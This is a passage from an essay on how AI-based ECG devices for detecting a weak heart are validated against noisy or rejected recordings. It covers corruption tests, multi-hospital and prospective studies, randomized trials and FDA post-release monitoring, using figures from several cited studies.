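Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four, but coverage differed greatly. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could install the device and find that it gave no answer for a third of its patients.

Carter and colleagues also ran the worst-case analysis that the FDA recommends, counting every rejected ECG as a wrong answer. Sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. Among the accepted ECGs, the device detected about 926 of 1,096 weak hearts (84.5%). If 926 is 76.5% of all the weak hearts in the study, there were about 1,210 in total, of which about 114 were among the 2,040 rejected ECGs. That is a rate of 5.6%, against 7.9% among the accepted ones, so the rejected patients were, if anything, healthier. This makes sense if most rejections were due to a machine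 setting, though the 321 patients rejected for other reasons could still be sicker than average without changing the total much.

The worst case is too harsh in one respect, because a rejected ECG is not a wrong diagnosis and staff can often record another. Other features of the study favored the device. Hospital staff tend to repeat a poor 12-lead ECG before they file it, so archived recordings are probably cleaner than those from an ambulance or a patient's home. All the patients had also had an ultrasound, which usually means a doctor already had a reason to examine the heart. The study excluded ECGs from patients whose pacemakers were driving the heartbeat, because the algorithm had not been trained on such ECGs. The researchers compared results by age, sex, race, medical history and ECG manufacturer, but not between clean and noisy recordings.

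### Tests before release

Corruption tests are the least expensive form of evidence, and their main advantage is that they need fewer patients. Carter and colleagues calculated that they needed 617 patients with a weak heart to show that sensitivity was above 80%, assuming a true sensitivity of 85%. If a regulator wanted the same proof for noisy recordings alone, and one recording in ten was noisy and 8% of patients had a weak heart, the study would need about 77,000 people. A corruption test can reuse the same 617 patients for every type and level of noise.

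Developers may test only the faults they have thought of. The filter setting behind the device's 1,719 lost ECGs, for example, is not in any noise database. Keeping whole noise types and devices out of training, as described earlier, reduces this risk but does not remove it. The FDA's draft suggests a useful addition, a precision study in which different operators record the same patient several times with different devices. The patient's condition stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the recording. This captures real differences in electrode placement and skin contact, but it does not work for a monitor that tracks a changing state, such as blood pressure during surgery.

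Retrospective validation at other hospitals takes more work, mainly to extract and match records, but it tests the model on data from real machines and real patients. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, warn that performance can drop catastrophically at hospitals with different ECG machines unless developers standardize how they process the signal. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* combines five external studies of weak-heart detection, with 101,875 patients, and finds a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. Apart from one study with only 100 patients, specificity ranged from 65% to 84%, or 160 to 350 false alarms for every 1,000 people without a weak heart. The review attributes the lowest specificity to the choice of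 threshold, so the range does not measure the effect of noise.

Such studies miss recordings that never reached the archive, for example because a nurse gave up after three attempts or a smartwatch user stopped trying.

Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) reviewed 108 studies in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* and found that most were retrospective and used either public benchmark datasets or patients from a single center. Studies on benchmark data commonly reported higher performance than larger clinical studies. Limited external validation and incomplete reporting of robustness were among the most common weaknesses.

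### Studies that count every attempt

A prospective study enrolls patients first and then records what happens to each of them, including those for whom the device gives no result. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*, the London study of an ECG-recording stethoscope, reports how many patients had a recording good enough for a prediction. At least 93% did with the stethoscope held at the best position on the chest, and 87% did with it in a handheld position. Many different operators made the 15-second recordings in ordinary clinics, so a new clinic should get similar figures.

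Supporters of such studies can point out that no other kind of evidence includes failed attempts. The main objection is the time and money required. Carter and colleagues estimated that they would need 12,340 patients if 5% had a weak heart. Extracting that many records from an archive is feasible, but enrolling that many people and giving each an ultrasound would take years and a large budget. Meanwhile, doctors would go on using tools that also make mistakes. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite a 2025 study in which conventional software misinterpreted 39% of ECGs. If a new model is better than that, each year of further testing also exposes patients to errors the model might have avoided.

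Prospective studies can also miss errors that depend on inattention. Kiely and colleagues doubt that such a study would work for the mother's heart rate problem, because staff who know that researchers are studying the error will look out for it. Prospective studies can miss rare harms too, as the calculation for 1,000 births showed.

Randomized trials compare patients whose doctors see the model's result with patients whose doctors do not. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) discusses two such trials of weak-heart detection. In a primary-care trial with 22,641 patients, the odds of a new diagnosis were 1.32 times as high when doctors saw the result. In a Taiwanese hospital trial with 13,631 patients, new diagnoses came 1.5 times as fast. Neither trial was designed to show whether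 patients lived longer or stayed out of the hospital. In both, about half of the patients the model flagged received no further examination, a problem similar to the ignored alarms in the fetal monitoring reports.

It seems reasonable to require stronger evidence when a missing or wrong result could do more harm. A device that prompts an ultrasound does limited harm when an artifact triggers it, so validation at several hospitals with a full count of rejected recordings may be enough. The case for prospective evidence is much stronger for a defibrillator that analyzes the rhythm during chest compressions, or a fetal monitor that replaces doubtful heart-rate readings, because there is no time for a second test.

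### Monitoring after release

In its draft, the FDA acknowledges that testing before release may not fully control the risks, because patients, equipment and habits change. It recommends plans that track shifts in the input data, including missing values, as well as changes in accuracy. But it generally does not require such a plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route unless the rules for that type of device call for one. In that route, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA may require a plan for new types of device and for those that need full premarket approval. Every manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

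Monitoring the inputs is easy and would have caught the filter problem at once. If a hospital that records 100 ECGs a day changes a setting and rejections rise from one a day to 32, the increase is obvious without a statistical test. The same monitoring would detect a batch of worn electrodes or a faulty wireless link.

Wrong results on accepted recordings are much harder to find, because doctors seldom check a negative result. In Carter and colleagues' study, 1.6% of the patients whom the device cleared had a weak heart. A hospital would have to scan about 600 randomly chosen cleared patients to have an 80% chance of noticing that this rate had doubled. Without these scans, it would depend on someone connecting a later illness to an ECG from months before. The fetal monitoring reports have the same weakness, since they include only deaths in which somebody suspected the monitor.

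Monitoring is useful only if the manufacturer can act on what it finds. Under final FDA guidance issued in August 2025, a manufacturer can agree on future changes with the agency in advance and then make them without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Such a plan could allow retraining on noisy recordings collected in use, provided that the new version passes the same corruption tests as the old one and performs no worse on clean signals.

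### Whether the tests predict failures in use

Each position depends on an assumption about how well early evidence predicts later failures, which hardly anyone has measured. If scores from corruption tests predicted which devices fail in hospitals, regulators could set a pass mark and ask for fewer large studies. Otherwise, specifying a noise test would mostly add paperwork, and the money would be better spent on prospective studies and monitoring.

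Answering the question requires test results and failure rates for the same devices, and both are hard to get. Bollmann and colleagues cite an independent comparison in which researchers could obtain only 4 of 51 published models for detecting a weak heart. Failure reports sent to the FDA do not include the number of recordings made, so failure rates cannot be calculated from them.

A study of one device at many hospitals would avoid part of this problem. Before installation, researchers would collect a few hundred archived ECGs from each of about 30 hospitals, along with each hospital's filter settings and typical artifacts. They would use this information to predict each hospital's rate of rejections and false alerts. After a year, they would compare the predictions with the actual rates, and scan a random sample of the patients the device had cleared to estimate how many sick people it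 missed.

Rejected recordings are probably the easier problem to detect before clinical use. A few ECGs recorded with Montefiore's usual settings could have revealed much of it before the device rejected 1,283 ECGs there. It is harder to find out whether a model that loses ten points of sensitivity under simulated electrode motion also misses more patients in a ward where electrodes often come loose. If it does, the manufacturer could print the corruption test results on the label to help hospitals choose between devices, but otherwise the label would give false reassurance.
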